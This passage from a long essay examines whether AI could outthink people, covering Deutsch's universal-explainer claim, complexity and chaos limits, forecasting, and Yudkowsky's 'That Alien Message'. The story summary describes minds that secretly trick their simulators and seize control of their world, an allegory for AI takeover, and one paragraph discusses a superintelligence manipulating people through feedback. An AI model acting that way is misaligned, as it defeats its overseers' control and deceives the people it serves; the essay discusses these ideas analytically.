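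Deutsch replies that the step from apes to people happened only once and cannot happen again. Unlike apes, people can create explanations, and he sees no further stage beyond being able to explain anything. He compares this with ways of writing numbers. Tally marks soon become unusable, but ten digits and a rule about their positions are enough to write every whole number, so no later system can write more of them. In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, he adds that whatever distinguishes people from apes must fit into the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He also told Patel that an ape's brain could probably hold a human mind if someone made intricate changes to its neurons.

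The comparison with numbers supports Deutsch less than it first appears to. Whole-number notation can express every whole number, but it cannot express a half or the square root of two, and mathematicians had to extend it each time they wanted a new kind of number. A system can therefore be complete within one domain and still leave out much that its users have not thought of.

His claim about apes also creates a problem for him. If an ape's brain could hold a human mind, the ape lacks only the software, but it couldn't acquire that software by thinking, even for a million years. Someone would have to operate on its brain to install it. A machine might have software that we couldn't acquire by thinking either, and then we too might need an operation.

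A limit on human understanding does not imply anything supernatural. Chimpanzees cannot understand quantum theory, but the phenomena it describes are still natural. McGinn likewise insists that consciousness has an ordinary natural explanation, which some other kind of mind might find easy. Deutsch's step from "people cannot explain this" to "this has no explanation" assumes that people can explain everything that has an explanation, which is the point in dispute.

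Deutsch's better argument is about the burden of proof. He told Patel that anyone who declares something impossible must explain why, because otherwise one could declare anything impossible. Mathematicians have explained why some problems are uncomputable, but nobody has given such an explanation for a limit on human understanding. Deutsch owes an explanation for his own view too. He admits that no experiment could refute his claim that all interesting problems are soluble, and he says in the Oxford Martin School essay that nobody is close to knowing how brains achieve what they do. Without a theory of how people create explanations, it seems too early to be confident that this ability has only one level. He is more careful in *The Beginning of Infinity*, where he finds it conceivable that there are other levels of universality and only tentatively assumes there are none.

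### Patel's objection and the critiques of 2025

If all people are universal explainers, then the least capable person should be able to explain anything the most capable person can. Patel raised this with Deutsch, citing a national literacy survey in which 21 to 24% of American adults scored at the lowest level and could not do things like find the expiry date on a driving licence. He asked whether these people could explain quantum computing, or invent one of the algorithms Deutsch helped discover.

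Deutsch answered that a group so large cannot all have defective brains, so the difference must be in what they have learned and want to learn. He mentioned a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but never will, because he doesn't want to enough to learn it. Patel objected that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families correlate at about 0.8, which suggests that much of the difference is in the brain's hardware. Deutsch suggested that adults may treat children differently because of some unnoticed trait that twins share, perhaps between the ages of three and a half and four and a half.

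That is possible, but the argument depends heavily on a cause that nobody has identified. The twin studies don't settle the matter either, because an IQ test measures what people do in an hour or so after an ordinary upbringing. The more important point for the unlimited-time test is that Patel asked about inventing as well as explaining, and Deutsch's answer was about learning. He may be right that nearly anyone could learn about quantum computers in a culture that already understands them. That would be evidence against the fourth reading but not the third.

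In two critiques from 2025, morningstar-daemon argues that Deutsch confuses an ideal with real minds. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* calls his view a category mistake, like concluding that all computers are equally capable because all are universal. Real computers differ in memory and speed, and no physical system is literally universal. Some explanations might therefore be accessible only to an AI. The second critique places chess programs, people and the ideal explainer on a single continuum, on which people are very general but still finite.

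This is a good objection to the claim that everyone is equally intelligent in practice. It is a weaker objection to the claim about unlimited time, because the test supplies the paper and the years that real people lack. But the test cannot enable a person to hold more in mind at once, so the objection is strongest on that point.

Two AI researchers publicly disagreed over a similar distinction in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, said that people only seem general to themselves, and gave their poor chess as an example. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general with universal intelligence. Any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but Hassabis holds that brains and large AI models can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time,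 memory and data. morningstar-daemon's *General Intelligence Is Not an Illusion* (2025) similarly argues that people can become competent in new fields, partly by moving their thinking into external formal systems, but doesn't claim that they are competent at every possible task. This position is easier to defend than Deutsch's, but it gives up the guarantee that people could understand anything.

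### Altman's question about quantum gravity

Deutsch has long maintained that training on ever more data will not by itself produce a mind. Telecom Live's *'Would that be enough to convince you'* recounts how he spoke live from Oxford with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was on stage in Berlin on 24 September 2025. Altman asked him about a future model, GPT-8, that worked out a theory of quantum gravity, which physicists have sought for about a century. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI* quotes a version in which the model could also tell the story of how it did so and why it chose that problem. Deutsch agreed that this would convince him.

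Deutsch's reason, in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, is that human thinking consists mainly of choosing what to care about. Science likewise starts when someone sees a problem and guesses at an explanation. His answer does not fit easily with what he said in another interview, reported in Digital Trends' *The father of quantum computing believes AGI will be a person*, that the sign of general intelligence would be a theory of what it is, and would not be "in the machine". A model's account of its motives is also produced by the machine, and a model trained on many scientists' memoirs could presumably write a plausible one.

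Deutsch would consider a GPT-8 that passed to be a person, and so no further beyond us than a very good physicist. Passing would leave the third reading open, since people might never have found the theory themselves. It would be evidence against the fourth reading, at least in this case, because the model has to explain its theory to people.

### Whether every answer comes in small enough pieces

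Researchers who study the insides of AI models have a practical version of the same disagreement. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that a model may use many concepts that people don't have, then states a conjecture called Explanatory Optimism. The strong form, which amounts to Deutsch's view applied to AI, is that people could understand everything a neural network does, given enough time, concise explanations, memory devices and other aids. A weaker form is that they could understand most of it.

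*On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* takes the opposite view, that some strategies cannot be broken into steps small enough for a person. It relates the size of step a person can manage to the roughly 20 watts the brain runs on. But power is energy per second, so a person with unlimited time could use as much energy as a data centre. The limit matters only if a single step has to fit into the mind all at once. The paper's main example, AlphaGo's 37th move, is not very persuasive either, because experts who first thought it was a mistake later recognised what it had achieved.

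Mario Krenn, a physicist at the University of Tübingen, expects computers to produce solutions in physics that physicists can no longer understand. He calls this unacceptable in a science whose purpose is understanding, according to 72news.ru's *Физик описал антиутопию будущего науки из-за ИИ* (2026), a report on a book by the journalist Grace Huckins. Krenn doesn't consider the situation hopeless, since tools that could themselves be neural networks might break such solutions into manageable pieces. In the same report, Been Kim, who worked on the AlphaZero study with grandmasters, says the study is far from science because a grandmaster can be content with finding better moves, while a scientist has to explain the method to colleagues.

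*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) raises the possibility of mathematics that people can verify but scarcely comprehend. Even if every line of a million-line proof is simple, someone may check each one, as the clerk could check each sum in the hand calculation, and still be unable to say why the theorem is true. Whether a shorter explanation exists depends on the theorem, and universality of any kind does not guarantee one.

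### Which readings remain open

The answer matters little for the risks from AI, because a large enough difference in degree would be enough to create them. Nobody in a real conflict gets unlimited time. A medieval lord could have understood gunpowder after a few weeks of lessons, but that ability would not have helped him on the day an enemy arrived with cannon. A machine that made ordinary mistakes could also do great damage if it controlled a power grid and acted in milliseconds.

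The argument from Turing and Deutsch rules out fewer forecasts about discovery than its supporters suppose. It is compatible with the first two readings, which concern only speed and numbers. Turing's step rules out an AI whose output no person could ever reproduce by following rules, but hardly anyone who predicts superhuman insight has that in mind. If people are universal explainers, which remains a conjecture, Deutsch's step would rule out the fourth reading for every answer that has an explanation. The conjecture is most plausible when the machine can teach patiently, because it can then look for steps that a particular person can follow.

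The third reading could still be true even if Deutsch is right. He says that people can in principle create any explanation, but he doesn't guarantee that a given person would ever create a particular one. An AI could therefore find things that people would understand once they saw them but would never have found themselves.

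## What no amount of intelligence can work out

An AI might have ideas that people would never have, but some questions are beyond any mind. Mathematicians have proved that no single procedure can answer every question of certain kinds. Other answers would take too long to compute, and many questions about the physical world depend on details that nobody can measure. These limits also restrict how far an AI could get ahead of people, because its lead can't exceed the gap between what people can work out and what any mind could.

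In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) point out that the gap between human and superintelligent performance can be small for opposite reasons. People already play noughts and crosses almost perfectly, so a superintelligence could hardly do better. Other tasks may be so hard that even a superintelligence would do them badly.

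### Questions with no general method

The halting problem is to find one method that can take any computer program and its input and always tell correctly whether the program will finish or run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no such method exists. If somebody had written one as a program called Predictor, a programmer could use it to write a second program, Contrary. Contrary takes the text of any program and uses Predictor to find out whether that program would finish if given its own text as input. Contrary then runs forever if the answer is "finishes", and stops at once if the answer is "runs forever". When Contrary is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what Predictor predicts, so nobody can write a Predictor that is always right.

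The proof rules out a single method for deciding whether every program stops, but it doesn't show that the question is unanswerable for any particular program. For example, a program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem stops only if the theorem is false. For more than 350 years nobody knew whether such a search would stop, until Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s. A cleverer mind might settle many more such cases.

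Turing's rule books for clerks give a rough idea of how much people have been able to work out. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, finished working out which rule books with five states and two symbols eventually stop if the clerk starts with blank paper. The slowest to stop takes 47,176,870 steps. Researchers have also written a rule book with fewer than 1,000 states that stops only if the standard axioms of mathematics contradict each other. By a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel, those axioms cannot prove that it runs forever, unless they are contradictory. A mind could add stronger axioms, but it would need some reason to trust them. Between five states and several hundred, there may be many rule books that a better mind could settle and people have not.

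Most researchers assume that the halting problem limits brains and computers alike. Genewein and colleagues mention an exception, the physicist Roger Penrose, who proposed that explaining consciousness may require physics that no computer can reproduce. If he were right, this limit could be lower for machines than for people.

### Problems that take too long

Suppose a school has 100 yes-or-no choices to make about its timetable and a list of conditions the timetable must meet, such as "Ms Hill teaches on Monday, or the laboratory is closed, or Year 9 has sport". Anyone can quickly check whether a finished timetable meets the conditions. But there are 2<sup>100</sup> (about 10<sup>30</sup>) possible timetables, and a machine that checked a billion billion of them every second would need about 40,000 years to try them all. With ten more choices, it would need 41 million years.

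Computer scientists call this problem satisfiability. If the conditions can be of any length, nobody knows a method guaranteed to be much faster than trying everything. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, note that even lowering the growth from 2<sup>n</sup> to 1.99999<sup>n</sup> would be new. Most researchers believe no method can solve every such problem quickly, but nobody has proved it.

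This ceiling restricts an AI less than the numbers suggest, partly because they describe the worst case. In a real timetable, a few conditions often settle most of the choices. If only one teacher knows Greek and she works on Tuesdays, the planner can rule out every timetable with Greek on another day. Good programs exploit this kind of structure. In 2006, researchers found and proved the shortest tour through 85,900 points on a computer chip, although the number of possible tours has more than 380,000 digits.

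A good answer is also often enough. For tours like this one, a method from 1976 quickly finds a route at most 50% longer than the best. Genewein and colleagues observe that approximate solutions often perform well with far less computing than the worst case would require. But approximation has limits too. The AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026 implies that, if the usual assumptions hold, no fast method can guarantee even slightly better worst-case results than the standard ones for many problems.

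People already get close to the best possible results on some practical problems, such as finding short routes through many cities, so a superintelligence would gain little on those. In problems where nobody has yet found any useful structure, it's hard to say how much there is to find.

### Limits that turned out to be wrong

Two of the best-known supposed limits were disproved in October 2026. One was for 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n<sup>2</sup> steps, and decades of work had made it only marginally faster. The other was for all-pairs shortest paths, the problem of finding the shortest route between every pair of n places, for which the standard methods take about n<sup>3</sup> steps. Researchers had hypothesized that nobody could lower either exponent, and had shown that, if so, many other problems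 could not be solved much faster either.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams report that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, discovered an algorithm that refutes both hypotheses. The exponents fall from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995. The two researchers simplified and strengthened the algorithm, and Claude checked the main results in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof.

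The algorithm relies on earlier work that had turned both problems into a question about multiplying tables of numbers. Multiplying two long, thin tables gives a large square one, but only some scattered entries of it matter for the answer. Standard fast methods compute the whole square. Claude's algorithm starts from a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 and leaves out the operations that affect only unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other multiplication methods and failed, but Coppersmith's method has a structure that makes most of the operations unnecessary.

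So people had had the main ingredients for more than 40 years, and at least two experts had been looking in nearly the right place. With more time, people might well have found the algorithm. They also had little trouble following it. Within weeks, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) presented a different solution in about five pages. Its method scrambles the numbers at random and writes them in binary. When two numbers have no 1s in the same position, adding them merges their 1s, and a technique from 2010 can find such pairs efficiently. The same approach refuted the corresponding hypothesis for sums of any odd number of terms, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams had listed as an open question. This fits the first reading, in which AI finds the answer sooner, better than the third.

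The practical gain is tiny. For a million numbers, n<sup>1.9992</sup> is about 1% less than n<sup>2</sup>, and the new method's extra overhead would outweigh that saving. Even if both methods had the same overhead, the new one would halve the work only for lists of about 10<sup>376</sup> numbers. The observable universe contains about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms.

Researchers had proved that 3SUM takes about n<sup>2</sup> steps for methods that only compare simple combinations of three of the numbers at a time. That proof is still correct, but the new algorithms do other things with the numbers. A limit proved for one kind of method may therefore not apply to a mind that thinks of another kind.

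An even more widely used assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, was disproved later that month. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that, for satisfiability with at most three alternatives in each condition, every extra choice multiplies the work by at least some fixed factor greater than one. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic each found an algorithm for which this factor approaches one as the number of choices grows.

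Here too the improvement is real but far from practical use. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimates that even an improved version of Anthropic's algorithm beats the best older methods only above about 2<sup>8,600,000,000</sup> choices. He also calculates that no algorithm of the same general type could beat them below about 2<sup>6,000</sup> choices. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, show that many of the limits derived from the hypothesis survive with slightly smaller exponents if an older, weaker hypothesis from 1990 is true.

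Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted the hypothesis, said he felt vindicated in an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). Impagliazzo expected no immediate consequences for almost anyone, but added that improvements usually follow a first breakthrough. The same attitude seems right for the new exponents, which show that experts can be wrong about where a limit is but don't show how far beyond it the true limit lies.

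### Chaos and the ten-day forecast

Predictions about the physical world are limited by measurement as well as computation. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force and the position of every object, and could calculate the whole future from them. Heninger and Johnson reply that nobody can know the positions exactly, and that in a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially. Even a superintelligence that knew all the laws of physics could not predict such a system for long.

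If errors double every T days, an initial error e grows to e × 2<sup>t/T</sup> after t days. A forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size E, so it lasts for

t = T × log<sub>2</sub>(E / e)

days. Making the initial error a thousand times smaller adds T × log<sub>2</sub> 1,000, or about ten doubling times. *HealDA* (2026), a paper on AI weather forecasting, gives a doubling time of roughly one day for the weather. Instruments a thousand times better would therefore buy about ten more days, and the ten days after that would require instruments a million times better than today's.

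Better thinking can also help by removing flaws in a forecasting model, which, according to *HealDA*, can make errors grow faster than they do in the atmosphere itself. If such flaws shortened the doubling time from a day to 0.8 days, a perfect model would make every forecast last 25% longer. After that, only better measurements would help, and only up to a point, because an error the width of an atom needs only about 53 doublings to reach 1,000 kilometres, the size of a large storm. In the real atmosphere, very small errors are also thought to grow much faster than large ones, so the logarithmic formula probably overestimates how long forecasts can last.

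Heninger and Johnson put the practical limit of weather forecasting at about ten days, after which simulations do worse than guessing from historical averages. Recent AI models, which learn from about 40 years of weather records, outperform the best physics-based simulations on many measures. However, they have not extended that limit much. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026), Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues found that forecasts stayed useful for 9.1 days with a model they trained and 9.3 days with Pangu-Weather, an established model.

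However, ten days is not a fixed limit on weather forecasting. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, tested how far ahead forecasts could reach from a better starting point. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they repeatedly adjusted the starting state given to the AI model GraphCast, mostly by amounts no larger than ordinary measurement errors, until its forecast matched what the weather did next. The error after ten days fell by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. In a smaller set of cases fitted over 32 days, the forecasts kept practical skill for 27.5 days and some detectable skill for 33.

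Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the right starting state required knowing the later weather. Vonich and Hakim present them as proof that such starting states exist. But the adjustments may partly cancel out GraphCast's own flaws instead of correcting the weather data. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, Pangu-Weather's four-day error fell by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast.

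In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast's internal numbers instead. The forecasts improved by a similar amount, so a good fit does not show whether the starting state or the model was wrong. They then accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts. This narrowed the gap between the two models' improvements from 64% to 10%, which suggests that at least part of the correction reflects the real atmosphere.

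Another reason for caution is Hassanzadeh and colleagues' finding that AI weather models lack the butterfly effect, the very rapid growth of the smallest errors, because their training records leave out small, fast motions of the air. The models learn how these motions affect large-scale weather on average, but not the rapid error growth they cause. When they ran a version of Pangu-Weather that forecasts in 1-hour steps instead of 24-hour steps, something like the butterfly effect appeared, and forecasts stayed useful for 2 days instead of 9.3. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports that four recent AI models also fail to reproduce the fast early growth of errors.

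GraphCast may therefore be missing the process that is supposed to limit forecasts. Vonich and Hakim answer that their forecasts matched the real weather, not another run of the same model, so small-scale errors may matter less to large weather systems than people thought. They could be right, but a fit made with hindsight is weak evidence of how far ahead the weather can be forecast without it. For now, the true limit could be anywhere from about two weeks to more than a month.

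Weather forecasting is another case where a supposed limit was far too low. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that skilful forecasting from past data alone would take about 10<sup>30</sup> years of records. That is how long the records would have to be to include a day that closely matches today. AI models manage with 40 years because they learn general patterns and don't need a matching day.

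### Averages and steering

A mind that can't predict single events may still predict their statistics. Nobody can say where a roulette ball will land, but after a million one-euro bets on red, a casino whose wheel has one zero can expect to be ahead by about 27,000 euros, give or take a thousand or two. Similarly, climate scientists can forecast how warm an average July will be without forecasting any particular day. Heninger and Johnson accept this for simple chaotic systems and think a superintelligence could do it better than people can. In other systems, the statistics shift unpredictably or depend on how the system started, so past averages are a poor guide for anyone.

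Someone who can act on a system may not need a long forecast. A person balancing a broom on one hand can't predict where it will be in a minute, but keeps it upright by watching it and making small corrections. In the simplest unstable system, the controller needs only a little more than one bit of information in the time the error would take to double if left uncorrected. Sensitivity to small changes also helps, because a small push can have a large effect.

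The ability to adjust to feedback weakens one of Heninger and Johnson's conclusions. They think it plausible that chaos in the brain makes some human behaviour impossible to predict, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to manipulate people precisely over a long time. But a skilled salesman can persuade a customer without predicting the whole conversation, by watching how the customer reacts and changing his approach. Chaos offers more protection against manipulation where the AI gets little feedback or has only one chance to act.

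Steering also requires a way to intervene. A system would need aircraft and close observation to redirect a hurricane with a well-placed disturbance, however well it understood the air. A system cannot steer past events or events it can only watch.

### Forecasting elections

Irreducible error is the part of a prediction's error that better reasoning cannot remove, because the necessary information is missing or the process is random. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that many important tasks have a lot of it and that people already perform close to the limit it sets. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly teams using simple automated tools. The economist Noah Smith quotes them in his newsletter, Noahpinion.

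A common way to score forecasts shows how little room there might be. The penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose that an event has a 70% chance given everything that anyone could know beforehand. A perfect forecaster who says 70% receives an average penalty of

0.7 × 0.3<sup>2</sup> + 0.3 × 0.7<sup>2</sup> = 0.21

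and a forecaster who says 60% receives 0.22. All but 0.01 of the second forecaster's penalty is irreducible. It would take roughly 340 independent questions of this kind before the perfect forecaster's lead clearly stood out from luck, and national elections don't come along that often.

The calculation assumes that nobody can learn anything more. If better polling could separate these elections into some with a 95% chance and some with a 5% chance, the best possible penalty would fall below 0.05. So an error that is irreducible with one set of data may be reducible with another. An AI that read every local newspaper might have more evidence than a human team, even if it reasoned no better.

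Narayanan and Kapoor combine two claims, and the second doesn't follow from the first. An election may be largely unpredictable while people still miss much of what is predictable. Sotala argues in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that prediction in general has limits, but that people aren't necessarily close to them. He cites a review by the psychologist James Shanteau in which weather forecasters and chess masters perform well but stockbrokers and intelligence analysts perform badly. Weather forecasters face the same task again and again and soon find out whether they were right. Poor performance in other fields may therefore reflect a lack of practice with feedback. A machine could partly make up for this by training on thousands of past questions, provided it had not already seen the answers.

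Smith himself wrote around March 2025 that AI had become much better at forecasting. This is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because a system can improve quickly until it matches the best human teams and then stop. They would be wrong if AI kept a clear lead over such teams across several hundred new questions, with both sides using the same information. Weather forecasting is a reason not to be too confident in their prediction, since AI models there have overtaken the best human-designed simulations despite a great deal of irreducible error.

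### Whether intelligence has an optimum

The AI researcher François Chollet made a more general argument for a low ceiling in March 2026. In posts that Smith quotes, he describes intelligence as a conversion ratio with an optimum, so a more intelligent mind gets more out of the same information, but no mind can get out more than is there. He compares improving intelligence to "making the ball rounder" rather than building a tower higher, and at some point the ball is nearly round. Chollet accepts that individual people are not quite at the optimum yet. He expects machines to have other large advantages, such as speed and unlimited memory, but thinks people can mostly get these through external tools.

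A guessing game illustrates such an optimum. A perfect player halves the remaining numbers with each yes-or-no question, so finding one number among 1,024 takes ten questions. Someone whose questions split the remaining numbers 60 to 40 needs about 10.3 on average, so even a superintelligence could hardly improve on that player. With splits of 90 to 10, the average rises to about 21.

Anyone can see how to split the numbers evenly in this game, but in science the hard part is often thinking of the possibilities. A scientist who has never thought of the right theory cannot tell how far they are from the optimum. Small shortfalls can also add up. In the earlier search example, thinkers who seem almost equally reliable on a single step perform very differently over 25 steps.

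The ideal reasoner that Genewein and colleagues describe makes the fewest prediction errors on average across all computable worlds, so Chollet is right that an optimum exists in theory. But nobody has measured how close people come to it. Chollet's claim that tools can replace the machine's other advantages also remains unresolved after the dispute about working memory.

Smith suggests, more narrowly, that people may be near the theoretical maximum in a few kinds of thinking, such as finding patterns in sparse data and forming everyday judgements. His example is the mathematician Terence Tao, who seems superhuman at mathematics but would sound like any fairly smart person when recommending a restaurant. Smith may well be right about restaurants, where a good choice depends mostly on the diner's taste. The example is weaker evidence about tasks where people rarely find out how much better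 they could have done.

The investor Clifford Sosin, whom Smith also quotes, says superintelligence has already arrived and has turned out to be incremental. He invites readers to talk to the AI model Fable 5 for an hour, then to their ten smartest friends, and decide which is smarter. But an hour's conversation is a poor test of his claim, because people can only judge the parts of an answer they can follow, and most conversations don't require an idea that nobody has had.

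Sosin's explanation is more persuasive. He compares knowledge to sparse facts, with reasoning filling the gaps between them. Where the gaps are predictable and answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and programming, better reasoning can work out almost anything. But most of what matters involves complex systems, such as living bodies, where a small gap in the facts can hide a large surprise. A smarter reasoner fills in more of the simple gaps but produces no new facts. Even so, people may have worked out only a small part of what follows from the facts they already have, and, as Yudkowsky has argued, the limit on what can follow from them need not be low.

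## How much can be deduced from data already in hand

Yudkowsky made the case for a very high limit in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008). It is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One day the stars begin to change, one per second, each becoming exactly 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer. People record the changes as a string of bits. The changes stop after 4,194,304 bits, or about a month and a half.

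Each group of 32 bits in the string closely resembles the group before it and the group 512 places earlier, so the groups seem to form a grid of 512 columns and 256 rows, like a picture. After years of work, two theories remain. One is that the grid shows objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other is that it is a cellular automaton, in which simple rules determine each cell from its neighbours. To guard against theories that merely fit data already seen, researchers show gifted students only the first 32 rows and check how well the students' theories predict the other 224.

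Ten years later a second grid arrives. Its first 128 bits fit small movements of the five-dimensional objects and rule out the leading automaton theories. The third grid reveals accelerations, which require a major correction, and the fifth looks almost exactly as the physicists expected. The grids are frames of a video from another universe, whose inhabitants are not very intelligent and seem to be running ours as a simulation. Humanity eventually learns enough to trick them and take control of their world. This takes half a billion years on Earth, but only three days in the other universe. In the story, the humans represent an AI and the aliens represent us.

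The story depends mostly on speed and the number of people, since a whole planet of gifted people spends ten years on each frame, so it illustrates the first two readings. Yudkowsky also invented the message, so the story can't show that real data contain as much information as his grids do. He concludes from it that even Einstein came nowhere near making efficient use of the available evidence.

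### Counting hypotheses in bits

Yudkowsky accepts that, on average, one more bit can eliminate at most half of the probability spread over the remaining hypotheses. But forty bits are enough to single out one of a trillion equally likely hypotheses, because 2<sup>40</sup> is about 1.1 trillion. If every bit of one grid were informative, the grid could single out one hypothesis from a set whose size is a number with more than 1.2 million digits. Yudkowsky complains that people assume a bounded quantity must be modest, when a bound can be as large as the one on a supernova's power.

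The ideal against which he measures Einstein is Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. Each hypothesis is a computer program that predicts the data. A program L bits long starts with a weight of 2<sup>−L</sup>, so every extra bit of length halves its weight. The reasoner then updates the odds between programs with the rule from the earlier drug example. In bits, the comparison between programs A and B is

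log<sub>2</sub>(odds of B over A) = length of A − length of B + log<sub>2</sub>[P(data | B) / P(data | A)]

Suppose theory A is 100 bits long and treats the data as coin flips, while theory B is 120 bits long and predicts every bit correctly. B starts about a million to one behind. Each bit it gets right doubles its odds relative to A, so the two are level after 20 bits, and after 40 bits B is about a million to one ahead. Roughly, a more complicated theory needs one bit of good evidence to make up for each extra bit of length.

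No computer can carry out the whole procedure, because it would have to know which programs run forever without making a prediction, and that is the halting problem. Even a restricted version can't be done by brute force, because there are about 10<sup>2,408</sup> possible programs of 8,000 bits. A real system would need some way to go almost directly to the promising ones. The bound on evidence therefore shows what a mind that had already thought of the right theory could settle from the data, but not how hard it is to think of that theory.

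### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky follows the story with a claim about real physics. He writes that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would come up with general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might not rank the theory above Newton's. He adds that it might need only one frame if it could see how a blade of grass bends.

titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, answered this passage in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). The post drew a long discussion, in which one commenter guessed that a program for general relativity would take less than a kilobyte, or about 8,000 bits, while a few images contain megabytes. Another objected that the program must also connect the laws to the picture by describing a planet, an apple and a camera, and that this would take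 far more bits than the laws. Even if it took a megabyte, a few seconds of uncompressed video would contain more raw data than that.

Most of this data is redundant, however, meaning a reasoner could have predicted it from the rest. In titotal's example, a 400-megapixel photograph taken in a dark room with the lens cap on is hardly more informative than one from a toy camera. Some redundancy is useful, because a perfectly compressed message looks like a series of coin flips, so the physicists in Yudkowsky's story would never have found the grid in it. But once someone has found a pattern, further repetition adds little.

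If an apple's acceleration is constant, its starting height, starting speed and acceleration determine its height in every frame. Three frames are just enough to work out these three numbers, so the fourth is the first that can test whether the acceleration really is constant. By the two-thousandth frame, there is almost nothing left to learn about the apple's motion.

Three video frames of a falling apple would not even give an accurate value for its acceleration. At 30 frames a second, an apple that starts from rest falls about two centimetres between the first frame and the third. If each measured position is typically off by a millimetre, the calculated acceleration will typically be off by more than 20%.

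### Theories that predict the same frames

A longer or sharper video would fix that problem, but it would not show why the apple falls. titotal lists several explanations besides masses attracting each other. The camera could be on a spaceship that accelerates at a constant rate, the ground could exert a constant force on everything, or objects might simply accelerate unless something stops them.

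All of these can produce the same frames. The ratio of probabilities in the updating rule is then exactly 1 for each frame, so the frames don't change the odds. A reasoner who starts out favouring one explanation by 1,000 to 1 still favours it by 1,000 to 1 after a million frames and a million years of thought. Statisticians say that the data do not identify the cause. More thought can still change the starting odds, for example by showing that one explanation is simpler than it looked or contradicts itself, but it can't make the frames favour either one.

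Theories that differ in principle can also be tied in practice. Under Newton's law, gravity gets slightly stronger as the apple approaches the centre of the Earth. Over a fall of h metres, this puts the apple ahead of one with constant acceleration by about

h<sup>2</sup> / 3R

where R is the Earth's radius. For a fall of one metre, that is 52 nanometres (billionths of a metre), while one pixel of a webcam picture a metre wide covers about a millimetre.

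titotal also considers two apples of 0.1 kg each, half a metre apart. Newton's law gives the force between them as

F = Gm<sup>2</sup>/r<sup>2</sup> = 6.67 × 10<sup>−11</sup> × 0.1<sup>2</sup> / 0.5<sup>2</sup> ≈ 2.7 × 10<sup>−12</sup> newtons

Dividing by the mass of one apple gives an acceleration of about 2.7 × 10<sup>−11</sup> metres per second squared. The post leaves out this division, so its accelerations and distances are more than ten times too small. Alone in empty space, the apples would meet after about 30 hours, not the five days that titotal gives. The correction doesn't change the conclusion.

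| Quantity | Size |
|---|---|
| One pixel, if the picture is a metre wide | 1,000,000 nanometres |
| Lead from strengthening gravity in a one-metre fall | 52 nanometres |
| Movement of each apple towards the other in ten seconds | 1.3 nanometres |
| The same movement in half a second, about as long as the fall | 0.003 nanometres |
| Width of a hydrogen atom | about 0.1 nanometres |

When two apples fall near each other, a gentle breeze pushes on each one several billion times harder than the other apple's gravity pulls on it. On camera, the apples fall side by side, which, as titotal points out, looks like evidence against the idea that masses attract each other.

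Averaging over many videos would help only up to a point. With random errors of a millimetre, it would take about 370 million falls to bring the average error down to 52 nanometres, even if the reasoner knew everything else about each fall exactly. Errors that always go the same way do not average out. For example, two apples close together may change the flow of air in a way that pushes them slightly together, and a reasoner that has never heard of air could easily mistake this for attraction. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in 1798, but he needed lead balls of about 160 kg, a delicate balance and a closed chamber to keep out draughts, a setup that would not appear in a video by chance.

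### Considering a theory and having grounds to believe it

titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that general relativity would have a decently high probability after the first frame or so. Yudkowsky's text is weaker than that, since it requires only that the superintelligence would be considering the theory. Much of the dispute comes from running these two claims together.

Under Solomonoff induction, the weaker claim is trivially true, because every computable theory is on the list before the first frame arrives. To consider a theory, a real system with limited computing power must work it out and keep it as a candidate, but this may need very little data. Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry of curved spaces in 1854, about 60 years before Einstein used it. In 1907 Einstein observed that someone in a small closed room cannot tell gravity from acceleration, and this became a starting point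 for general relativity. So a mind that was very good at mathematics and had plenty of time might well put general relativity on its list after watching an apple fall.

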